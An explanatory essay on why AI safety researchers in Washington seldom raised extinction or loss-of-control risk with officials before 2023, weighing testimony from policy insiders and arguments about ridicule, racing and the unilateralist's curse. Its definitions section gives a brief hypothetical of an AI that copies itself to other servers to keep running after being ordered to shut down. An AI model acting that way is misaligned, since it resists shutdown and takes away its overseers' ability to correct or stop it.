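# The avoidance of existential-risk language in Washington AI policy work before 2023

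## Who avoided talk of extinction, and what did they avoid saying?

From about 2018 until early 2023, a number of AI policy researchers in Washington worried that advanced AI systems might one day escape human control and that humanity might not survive it, but they seldom said so to the officials they advised. They tended to talk instead about competition with China, the security of the United States, accidents with unreliable systems, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile states. Nobody wrote this practice down as a rule, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the later recollections of participants, some of whom wanted the practice to end. It faded quickly in the spring of 2023.

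### The risks in question

The terms "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" describe how bad an outcome would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike that left no survivors would be a clear example. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that need not end humanity, such as a pandemic that kills a hundred million people but leaves survivors who can rebuild.

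Congress put definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk into law on 23 December 2022. Govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report back within a year. The law's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but it doesn't mention AI by name. The phrase "existential risk" was therefore respectable enough for a statute, but the researchers hesitated to apply it to AI.

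Other terms describe how the harm comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has a model find a way into a hospital's computer network. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This would occur if a company ordered a system to shut down, but the system had already copied itself to servers elsewhere and kept running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, limits the term to cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

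Misuse of AI might in principle cause extinction, for example if a terrorist group used it to design a pathogen, and loss of control might do damage that stops far short of extinction. Experts disagree widely about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who find extinction by this route plausible, and others who think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the idea long ago, but it is hard to convey. A listener has to accept that systems could become able to undermine human control, that they would have some tendency to do so, and that people would give them the access they needed. Misuse is much easier to accept, because officials already know about hackers and hostile armies.

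### The people and their organisations

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many adopted longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. This made AI a natural concern, since they thought it could cause human extinction.

Akash remarks in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a December 2023 dialogue about his 50 to 70 meetings on Capitol Hill, that many people doing safety work in Washington do not call themselves effective altruists or longtermists. A better name for the group is "safety-motivated policy researchers", meaning people who entered AI policy work chiefly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk, whatever their employer's stated mission. One commenter on the dialogue recalls being among the first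 to try such work in Washington, in 2018.

Recruitment soon became organised. In 2019, the movement's careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, published *Working in US AI policy*. In the version revised in July 2023, the organisation sees room for perhaps hundreds of people to build expertise in the field. It expects them to move between AI companies, think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and government, including the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. It also advises that work on current issues can build the trust, relationships and expertise needed later for harder questions about advanced AI.

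Three organisations recur in this account. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple has given over $4 billion through it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI, semiconductors and biotechnology for policymakers. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in 2019. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It matters here mostly for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that it published on 30 May 2023.

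A job at one of these places proves little about whether a person privately feared extinction. Open Philanthropy's public write-up of its 2019 grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists a founding team that includes Helen Toner, who had come from Open Philanthropy, along with a former China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a cyber policy official from the Pentagon.

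The network reached well beyond think tanks by the autumn of 2023. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed a Politico investigation that found more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three of the senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay such salaries. Lazzaro's account is second-hand and hostile, and it includes critics who feared that attention to long-term risks would crowd out rules that bind technology firms today. It is good evidence of where the fellows worked in October 2023, but it provides no evidence of what their predecessors told anyone in 2020.

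### How a think tank gets its way

Think tanks influence policy indirectly. Their researchers write papers, give briefings, and testify before committees, and some take their views into government jobs. Open Philanthropy's write-up lists two of these routes among CSET's founding goals: offering practical policy options through briefings and written work, and training people for key policy posts.

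Controls on chip-making equipment are an example of the first route. Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the centre had begun in 2019 by asking what progress in AI depends on. Its researchers concluded that a few kinds of machinery were chokepoints, above all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that a single Dutch company makes. Restricting their sale to China could slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry, because no other supplier could step in. The US government later imposed controls, and Toner's interviewer counted CSET among the groups whose analysis led up to them. It is hard to say how much of the credit CSET deserves, and Toner has an obvious interest in the answer.

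All of this depends on busy people choosing to listen. Akash mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director, and he describes them as having about a hundred priorities each. They wanted basic facts about AI, and many asked whether he had draft legislation. Staffers in that position have little time to check a visitor's claims, so they have to go by reputation. They can stop taking a researcher's calls if he seems like a crank to them.

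Open Philanthropy funded CSET in large part because of the standing of its people. Before backing the centre, it spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy reported that they found him credible and well informed, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

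The Overton window is the range of positions that people can voice in politics without others dismissing them as extreme, and it varies with the audience. On LessWrong, the web forum where Akash's dialogue appeared, people routinely discuss extinction from AI. Before 2023, safety-motivated researchers commonly believed that the subject lay outside the window in congressional offices, and that raising it there would make them look strange. Such a belief is hard to correct because the people who hold it avoid the conversations that would test it. The vast majority of the AI governance researchers Akash asked in 2023 had never spoken to a congressional staffer about anything.

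### The norm, and three ways of following it

The norm with policymakers was to lead with security, competitiveness, accidents or misuse, and to leave extinction out or mention it late in a list.

Whether people avoided the subject depended on their audience. The same person might discuss human extinction freely with colleagues over dinner and leave it out of a briefing the next morning. People also avoided giving certain reasons more than they avoided proposing certain policies. A policy ask is a specific action that someone requests of government, such as a bill, a rule or a budget line, and people can defend the same ask with quite different arguments. For example, a researcher might defend a rule that companies must report their largest AI training runs because the systems might slip out of human control. That argument is direct, meaning that it names loss of control or extinction as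 the reason. If the same researcher defends the rule as a way to keep track of technology that China might steal, the argument is indirect, because it rests on something other than the researcher's main worry. The indirect argument may still be true, and the researcher may sincerely believe it.

Critics and defenders of the norm often treat three different behaviours as one. One is silence, where the researcher says nothing about extinction or loss of control. Silence is the hardest of the three to identify, because a researcher who fears extinction but doesn't mention it can write the same paper as someone who has never thought about it. Many AI governance researchers were also silent in a more ordinary sense, since they wrote for one another and had no dealings with officials.

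Some people mentioned the worry but gave it little emphasis, as Akash says he did. In his meetings of May and June 2023 he included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, but it was rarely his main point, and he says he would now give it more weight. In a later comment under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he adds that his list drew on an overview of catastrophic risks that included malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI, and that the first two felt less speculative. He was willing to discuss extinction, and cited the Center for AI Safety's statement to staffers once it was published, but he played down the explanation of how an AI could escape human control. A researcher can therefore mention extinction without explaining loss of control, or the reverse.

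If a researcher who worried about extinction told an official that he didn't, or that the worry was baseless, he would be deceiving the official, whereas choosing what to emphasize need not be deceptive. Akash complains of a culture that discouraged him and his peers from being direct, by which he means saying what they actually thought instead of what would be well received, but he does not accuse anyone of lying about the worry.

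### A short chronology

- 2015: Open Philanthropy starts to fund work on AI safety, by Coefficient Giving's own account.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy, which had begun as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Tuna–Moskovitz foundation Good Ventures, becomes independent, as GiveWell (2017) records.
- 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny serves as a commissioner.
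- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards the grant that launches CSET.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Toner dates the great surge of interest in AI on Capitol Hill from this point.
- 23 December 2022: the statutory definition of existential risk becomes law.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in the training of more powerful systems.
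- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.

People still dispute whether caution protected the credibility of those who practised it, so that officials were willing to listen to them once the subject could be discussed openly. They also dispute whether it delayed attention to loss of control, because the people who understood the problem best had spent years talking to Washington about something else. Both could be true. Akash, who wanted more directness and later helped to start an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, grants that some people in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they thought, but he also believes that the culture of caution slowed new policy efforts considerably.

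## How good is the evidence that such a norm existed?

Both disputes assume that researchers did hold back. The clearest public statement that they did comes from Akash, who began working on AI governance only in March 2023. He is open about the limits of what he knows, but his account of what people believed before then, the period that matters most here, is hearsay.

### Akash's testimony

Akash made the statement in a comment under his dialogue, replying to a somewhat exasperated reader who had asked what people in AI governance actually do. He said they had kept to research even more before GPT-4, when many people believed "you will look weird/crazy" for raising extinction from AI with policymakers. He added that he didn't know how true this was.

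So he was sure that people held the belief, but unsure whether officials would have reacted that way. The belief alone would be enough to create the norm, because people who expect ridicule will keep quiet whether or not they would have faced any. However, he doesn't name anyone who held it, and "many" could mean most of the field or the handful of people he knew.

Other parts of his account are first-hand. Before approaching any congressional offices, he consulted roughly 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought his plan was important and neglected, but weren't sure what to make of it. Several were in favour, especially if he used particular tactics. One "fairly prominent" person explicitly told him not to do it.

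The Center for AI Safety still approved the trip, and Akash went, so this was far from a ban. Akash doesn't give the prominent person's reasons, which may have had nothing to do with extinction. Akash had done little policy work before, and he reports a fear in Washington, which he thought reasonable, that clumsy newcomers would damage the efforts of people already there. Someone with that fear might have objected to his visiting Congress whatever he planned to say.

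Rumours later spread that he had acted on his own without regard for anyone else's view. He says this was untrue, and he regrets not having circulated a document setting out his reasoning and listing the people he had consulted. The episode suggests that people in the field paid attention to who spoke to Congress on its behalf, but it does not show that they controlled what those speakers said.

Akash's complaint that Washington's AI safety community discouraged directness is better evidence because he felt the pressure himself and was surprised by how strong it was. He found the community too dismissive of new policy efforts in general and too protective of existing ones.

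Even if people still discouraged directness in May 2023, after GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, they may not have discouraged it as much in 2021. The subject was more obscure in 2021, which suggests the pressure was at least as strong then, but it could also have grown in 2023. Congress had suddenly become interested in AI, so established researchers had more to lose from a newcomer's mistake than they'd had two years earlier.

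Akash also had a stake in his account being believed. He recommended that readers donate to the Center for AI Policy, which he had helped start, and he disclosed that its founder, Thomas Larsen, was a friend. If the established groups had been too timid, donors had a reason to fund a blunter one. He may well have been right, but his account needs support from people who were in Washington earlier and had less to gain.

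### Other admissions

The commenter who recalls trying this work in Washington in 2018 is one such person. The commenter blames that failure on a lack of social skills, and warns others to have people in Washington judge their personality before moving there. The commenter also describes a near-universal belief in the city that destructive competition is inevitable, and says that colleagues permanently look down on anyone who reveals hope for the world.

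If the comment is accurate, the stigma it describes would have discouraged earnest talk about saving humanity from AI. But that stigma is attached to hope, and the commenter doesn't report being told to avoid the subject of extinction. Parts of the comment are also hard to take at face value. The commenter guesses, with more than 90 per cent confidence, that years in Washington have had intense psychological effects on the AI safety people there, but gives no evidence.

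A LessWrong curator has since made the more modest admission that they had at times been more cautious in communicating their views about AI than they now wished, and that prevailing messages of caution had contributed significantly. The admission is believable partly because the curator was not a campaigner and found the argument for more courage only moderately convincing. It is first-hand evidence that such messages circulated and that at least one person heeded them. But the curator gives no dates and mentions neither Washington nor policymakers, so the caution might have concerned blog posts or conversations with colleagues.

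### Perhaps they had little to ask for

Another commenter under Akash's dialogue offers the simpler explanation that governance researchers stayed away from government because, until recently, they had very few policies to ask for. Much of the field's research was meant to help AI companies make their own systems safer. The commenter knew of one person who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had nothing for that person to request.

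The commenter credits this explanation to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and mostly agrees with it, but says they didn't work in AI governance at the time. Someone else in the thread doubts it, arguing that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the subject more prominent and acceptable, and that government people then began asking for concrete suggestions, not that researchers suddenly finished the groundwork in 2023.

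One way to test the two explanations is to look at what researchers proposed once they started talking. Their 2023 proposals should have been mostly new if they'd had few ideas before, and mostly old if they had been holding back. It looked to Akash as though people were mostly sharing thoughts they already had, and he saw little sign that public proposals had become more concrete. He cites a list by Muehlhauser, which includes items such as licensing and information security requirements but nothing like the text of a bill.

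But people who had never worked out what to ask for would probably also produce a list of loose ideas. Akash gives several reasons why concrete proposals remained scarce, and most of them have nothing to do with looking strange. He says that drafting a bill is difficult, forces the writer to sound more certain than an academic paper does, and raises questions that many researchers find dull, such as which agency should do the job. He also blames excessive gatekeeping, though, which he thinks discouraged intelligent people from writing good bills.

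The two explanations probably reinforced each other. People who expect officials to dismiss them don't spend months drafting a bill, and without a bill they have less reason to risk embarrassment. But a shortage of specific requests explains only why researchers didn't approach officials, not why someone already briefing officials about AI would leave out the danger that worried him most. The best evidence about such omissions comes from people who had worked inside Washington institutions.

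### Insiders on how to talk to officials

Tantum Collins had worked at DeepMind and on the national security team of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) introduced their long interview with him as a rare chance to talk to an insider who was willing to speak openly. Evidently most insiders were guarded, although people who have worked in government often have ordinary reasons to be.

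Collins advised technical experts to cut the jargon and philosophical abstraction, read political news, and connect their case to things policymakers already care about. Many policymakers worry about competition with China, for example, so an expert could argue that leading in AI safety would be good for a country's scientific prestige. He said a policymaker who might otherwise dismiss the idea as techno-utopianism will pay more attention "if you are willing to cheapen yourself a little bit" in how you sell it. He warned against taking this too far.

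Here an insider comes close to recommending the indirect argument. By using the word "cheapen", Collins concedes that the speaker gives something up, and his advice makes sense only if the plain version would often fail. But he gave it in October 2023, months after open discussion of extinction began, and he was talking about policymakers' habits in general. He didn't describe anyone telling him to keep quiet about extinction.

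He also thought that people had little need to disguise some of the worries. He told Wiblin and Harris that institutions across the US government had long worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the fear that AI would make these worse fitted their existing priorities. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could say so to a biosecurity official without seeming odd. Collins noted that officials whose work reduces such risks might not describe it the way an effective altruist would. He stressed that he had seen only a small part of the government. If he was right about that part, any pressure to avoid the subject would have fallen mainly on people who worried about loss of control, since nobody in government had spent decades preparing for that.

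Helen Toner is better placed to describe the years before 2023, because she was part of CSET's founding team. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours asked her a listener's question about how she managed to be so normal around so many people who weren't. She replied that she enjoyed translating between the "weirdo existential risk community" of the San Francisco Bay Area and the "more staid national security community" in Washington, and that she found it fun to work out each side's assumptions and social norms.

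Translators choose different words for different listeners, so her answer fits the idea that people adjusted their language in Washington. But she was giving a good-humoured answer to a question about her personality, and she never described a rule against mentioning extinction in a conversation of more than two hours. She did say it was bad for people to feel they must self-censor, but she was talking about Washington's hawkish consensus on China.

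Her silence on the point is weak evidence, since her interviewer didn't ask whether CSET had avoided the subject. She also has little reason to volunteer that it had, because CSET relies on its reputation for having no agenda and gets much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. If its early papers did conceal a fear of extinction, admitting this would hurt CSET. But she told 80,000 Hours that most of her colleagues do not come from the existential risk community, so many of them may have had no such fear to conceal.

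Toner gave some reasons to think the fear of looking strange had a basis. She said people tune out a researcher if they expect every paper to conclude that the risks are very high and the remedies must be severe. She also said that in 2025 the idea of AI systems acting as independent agents was still too much like science fiction for the military. She had noticed members of Congress asking more about superintelligence in the previous six to twelve months, and thought this was probably partly because the heads of AI companies had begun to discuss such things in their own words. That had made it possible to raise the subject in a way it hadn't been before.

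Another of her observations suggests that much of the silence was accidental. She said that many people in Washington have never come across the arguments because the discussions take place within self-contained social groups and online networks.

### Advice to newcomers

Most of this testimony dates from after the norm had faded. Career advice is useful because some of it was written at the time, for people about to start work in Washington.

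80,000 Hours announced its guide to US AI policy careers on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. The guide opened with a call for people to build expertise in policy relevant to "the long-term effects" of AI. The version revised in July 2023 added "potentially catastrophic risks" to the same sentence. The summary of the guide in the 2019 announcement warned that a race to the bottom on safety might keep AI from yielding "substantial benefits to society", but did not mention extinction or catastrophe.

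This is odd, because readers of that forum were among the people least likely to find talk of extinction strange. 80,000 Hours may have been writing for a wider audience, since it had talked to senior officials, federal employees and congressional staffers while preparing the guide, and some of them might well have read it. Or it may have thought that its readers would already know what "long-term" meant. The change in 2023 is what one would expect if a norm had relaxed, but it is a change to only one sentence, and organisations rewrite old web pages for many reasons.

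An undated piece of careers advice on the same forum, *long term ai policy strategy research and implementation*, is more explicit about caution. It recommends the path only to people who are convinced of the importance of long-term AI safety, and advises them to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting key people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". The reason it gives is that it is easy to make things worse by accident. It refers to the unilateralist's curse, in which a risky step that many people could each take alone will happen if just one of them misjudges the risk.

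Newcomers who followed such advice would have kept quiet for years, even though it was not an instruction to hide anything. If enough people followed it, the advice may also help explain why the field had so few policy proposals.

Washington policy professionals gave blunter guidance in a summer series of talks for effective altruists, held when much think-tank work had gone remote. More than 500 people signed up. The speakers advised newcomers to read mainstream publications, mirror the language they found there, and keep a low profile online. They warned that policy professionals are careful even about who they are seen with. One speaker suggested that people who really didn't want to self-censor could become advocates or journalists, although they too would have to keep their audiences in mind.

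That last remark presupposes that many policy jobs involve some self-censorship. But most of this would have been sensible advice for any young person who wanted a security clearance or a job in Congress. It covered drug use, abrasive manners and regrettable posts online, and none of it singled out extinction from AI. A newcomer who feared extinction could still easily have concluded, without being told, that he should keep that to himself too.

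### Evidence against a strict rule

Public documents are evidence against the idea that the movement concealed its motives from Washington. In the 2019 announcement, 80,000 Hours said that it wanted more people in government who were concerned about AI's effects "over the long-term." Open Philanthropy published its grant to CSET. Any journalist or congressional staffer could have read these documents, though their wording may have been mild.

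80,000 Hours also tells its readers to be "thoughtful and honest", and warns that any sort of scheming can be harmful in a field as uncertain as AI policy. In the same guide, it says it believes advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Both passages come from the version revised in July 2023, when candour had become much less risky, so they are weak evidence about earlier years. However, the advice to be careful to avoid doing harm is older, since a section with that title was already in the guide's 2019 contents list.

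The law that Congress passed in December 2022 is a better counterexample. It defines existential risk, so someone must have discussed human extinction with legislators or their staff, and the phrase evidently didn't stop the bill from passing. This counts against the idea that the word "extinction" was unmentionable on Capitol Hill. But it doesn't show that a researcher could comfortably have linked the word to AI, which the law never names. The omission fits with a norm against naming AI, but it fits just as well with drafters who were thinking mostly about pandemics.

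There is also little sign that anyone was in charge. Akash believes many people overestimate how much goes on behind the scenes in Washington, particularly in dealings with Congress. He knew of a few semi-secret efforts but mostly didn't think anyone "has the ball". A secret, disciplined strategy of avoiding the subject would have needed someone to set and enforce it. None of these witnesses describes a written instruction, or a person who lost a job or a grant for speaking plainly.

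### How widespread, and how deliberate?

The evidence is much stronger for a habit of avoiding the subject than for a rule against raising it. Safety-motivated researchers commonly expected to look foolish if they brought up extinction from AI, and the advice they received would have reinforced that expectation. Such a habit can spread without anyone planning it, as when a newcomer asks a dozen experienced people whether to speak to Congress, hears a lot of doubt and one firm no, and passes similar doubts on to the next person who asks.

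Individuals could still have avoided the language deliberately, without being told to. A researcher might, for example, have cut a paragraph on loss of control because a Pentagon reader would laugh at it. Given how Collins and Toner describe their audiences, it is reasonable to think that some people did this. But neither of them admits to having done it before 2023, and Akash, who admits to having played down loss of control, did so in the summer of that year.

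It is even harder to say how common such decisions were. Most governance researchers had no contact with policymakers, so they never faced the choice. Some of those who did brief officials worried about extinction, but nobody knows what share. A few dozen people may have deliberately held back, or far fewer.

The witnesses are also unrepresentative. People who resented the caution had a reason to write about it, and they wrote on LessWrong, where readers value frankness. Those who thought discretion served them well have mostly stayed quiet. Hindsight also distorts the accounts, because once open talk of extinction had proved possible in 2023, earlier caution could easily look more foolish, and perhaps more coordinated, than it felt at the time.

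Nobody appears to have surveyed these researchers between 2018 and 2022. A short anonymous questionnaire could have asked whether they feared extinction from AI, whether they had briefed an official in the past year, and whether they had left that fear out of the briefing. Old drafts and emails might still provide some evidence, particularly if an early version of a policy paper discussed loss of control and the published version did not.

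## Why did they hold back, and was it honest?

People most often cite fear of ridicule. They argue that an official who thought of extinction from AI as science fiction would have discounted everything else a visitor said, even about chip exports. This argument depends on how officials would really have reacted, and two public episodes give some idea.

### Would officials have laughed?

In October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, following five public workshops and 161 written submissions. The report described the fear that machines might become too intelligent for people to understand or control, leaving humanity "extinct at worst". It noted that science fiction had long told such stories and that some industry leaders had recently taken up the theme.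 It concluded that the fear should have little effect on current policy, since machines with general human-level intelligence were at least decades away.

They also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

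This was a polite dismissal, and the council even allowed that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence. But a researcher could easily conclude from it that mentioning extinction was bad tactics. If the same policies follow either way, mentioning it adds nothing to the case for them and might make policymakers less willing to listen. People worried about superintelligence knew of the passage because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to the problem, reproduced it within days in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

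The council's claim holds only for mild measures. Research into making AI reliable is worth funding in either case, but hardly anyone would stop companies from training larger models just to protect privacy. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, by a writer who published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argues that the council made weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated AI.

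Other people around the government were blunter. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, told the Defense Department that most computer scientists found talk of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". Hillary Clinton wrote in her memoir that trips to Silicon Valley during her presidential campaign had alarmed her about AI, and that her staff lived in fear of her bringing up "the rise of the robots" in Iowa.

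On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned the National Governors Association directly about AI at its meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, Musk replied that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation, and that governments had to regulate it early because it would be too late by the time they reacted.

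None of the reports mentions laughter. In Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), John Hickenlooper, then governor of Colorado, recalled that "you could have heard a pin drop", and said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He talked about weaponry and about cutting off a city's electricity or water, which sounds more like a cyberattack than like machines escaping control. Doug Ducey of Arizona was unconvinced, but he objected to regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", not to discussing the subject.

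The scorn came mostly from people who worked on AI. Several gave their views in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's obsession a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and told readers to distinguish science from science fiction. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, called Musk's remarks alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away.

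Musk soon toned down his request. On a Tesla earnings call in August, he said he wanted the government to have "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight, and that he wasn't asking anyone to stop developing it (Korosec 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*).

Musk's reception is a poor guide to how a junior researcher would have fared. He was famous and very rich, and his host had business reasons to be polite, since Nevada had given Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package for a battery factory (Rindels, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*). Still, the episode suggests that some politicians would listen, and that researchers who feared ridicule were partly wrong about where it would come from. A staffer who took the warning seriously would probably have called a computer science professor to check it, and in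 2017 the professor might well have told him to forget about it.

### The fear that government would act too soon

Officials might have laughed and done nothing, but Open Philanthropy worried that they might do too much. In January 2019 it awarded CSET $55 million over five years. One risk it listed in its public write-up of the grant was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring about heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, which could be premature and harmful. Open Philanthropy took comfort in its belief that CSET shared its caution and was "well-positioned to communicate carefully".

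The argument for avoiding talk of extinction would go roughly as follows. Alarmed officials want to act, but while the technology is poorly understood they will probably act badly, and bad rules are hard to repeal. Few things are more alarming than human extinction, so it is better not to raise it yet. Open Philanthropy did not state that conclusion. It never explained what careful communication would leave out, and it may have meant only that CSET wouldn't exaggerate. But CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so they knew what their main funder expected of them.

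Open Philanthropy was also fairly candid about its worries. It wrote that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects" such as arms races, and that national security officials often neglected these while pursuing technological superiority. Richard Danzig's report "Technology Roulette" takes the same view. A congressional staffer who read Open Philanthropy's page would have learned that CSET's funder feared serious accidents, although the page does not use the word "extinction".

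In 2019 it was reasonable to doubt that Congress could write good rules for systems that nobody had built. But waiting was also risky. Hickenlooper's takeaway from Musk's talk was that by the time government regulates an industry, everyone has an interest to protect, and any rule takes something away from someone. The record can't show which risk was greater, because Congress passed no sweeping AI regulation in those years.

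A researcher who didn't know how officials would respond could consistently fear both ridicule and overreaction, odd as the pair may sound, because he might worry that most would scoff and a few would panic. But if he treats both reactions as reasons not to speak, hardly any likely reaction would be a reason to speak, so he will stay silent whatever he learns about Congress.

### The fear of starting a race

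Officials might also have drawn the wrong lesson. A Pentagon official who hears from a researcher that AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity may decide that the United States had better build it before China does. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* criticizes talk of doomsday for this reason, arguing that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it.

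Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and unemployment, reacted in nearly this way in 2017. He told Discover that Musk's fears were legitimate but concerned developments probably at least 30 to 50 years away. He still opposed any immediate restriction on AI, mainly because the United States was competing with China and could not risk falling behind.

The best-known academic treatment of the problem, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), examines the language of racing rather than the language of existential risk. People were increasingly describing military and commercial AI as a race, and governments and companies that think they are in one may cut corners on safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on this work, warns that competitors come to see ethical considerations as "impediments", and that even an imagined race makes precautions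 and cooperation less likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was concerned about extinction too, since he was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*.

Competition with China was one of the standard substitutes for talk of extinction, which makes it awkward to offer fear of a race as a reason for the Washington norm. A researcher who kept quiet about extinction to avoid starting a race, and then urged Congress to stay ahead of China, was encouraging one anyway.

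He could have argued from accidents instead. In April 2019 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, promoted a Foreign Affairs article (2019) which argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems. A defence official could accept this case for safety, and it didn't rely on beating anyone. But the article also said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" because the real threat would come from humans. A researcher who privately feared loss of control could honestly have endorsed the argument about rushing, but not the claim about a robot uprising.

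The framing of AI as an arms race has outlasted the norm of avoiding existential-risk language. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays against that framing, and Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the contributors' warning that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling.

### The unilateralist's curse

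Some of the careers advice for newcomers cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason for caution. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each follows his own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is likely to have overestimated the benefits. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford philosopher, introduces the idea in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) with the example of auctions, where the bidder who values the item most wins and so has often paid too much.

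The chance that someone takes a harmful step can rise sharply with the number of people able to take it. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent for one person and 64 per cent for 20, even though each person is equally careful.

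One advocate who clumsily told Congress that AI might kill everyone could make the subject look foolish for the whole field. People in the field did reason this way. A commenter on LessWrong recalls that just before the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023, one of the most senior people in AI governance was saying that the letter was stupid and would make later policy work much harder. The commenter doesn't name the person, so nobody can check the story.

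Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. The EA Forum entry on the unilateralist's curse suggests that a group could make decisions together, talk before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to other members. Akash followed the second suggestion almost exactly when he consulted 10 to 20 people before going to Congress.

Whether the curse justified silence is much more doubtful. It matters most when a single act does lasting damage, as when someone released rabbits in Australia, one of the forum's own examples. A bad meeting with a legislative assistant would probably not do that kind of damage. The subject was also already public. The White House had discussed human extinction in a public report in 2016, and Musk had raised it at a meeting of governors, so no researcher in 2019 could have kept it from Washington by staying silent.

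Deference also causes errors. Suppose a step would be beneficial but needs the consent of all 20 people in a group. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block the step 64 per cent of the time. Akash would never have visited Congress under such a rule, because one prominent person told him not to. People who defer to the same few senior people also stop judging independently. If those senior people are wrong about how Congress would react, everyone makes the same mistake and nobody checks.

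History doesn't clearly support conformity either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that the historical record does not support their principle.

### A shortage of policy asks

Muehlhauser reportedly argued that researchers had little to ask Congress for. If so, they might reasonably have seen no point in frightening people before they had something to ask for. Open Philanthropy conceded that its grant to CSET could easily be premature, because the potential benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, which made it hard to give useful advice.

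Musk ran into this difficulty in 2017. When Ducey asked him what governors should do about rogue robots, he said they should first find out what was going on in the field. Rindels reports that he had in mind regulators like the Federal Aviation Administration, who would tell companies to pause and make sure a system was safe. He did not explain how anyone would test an AI system for safety. In 2017 nobody could have written a checklist of faults to look for in a superintelligence, like the ones aircraft inspectors use.

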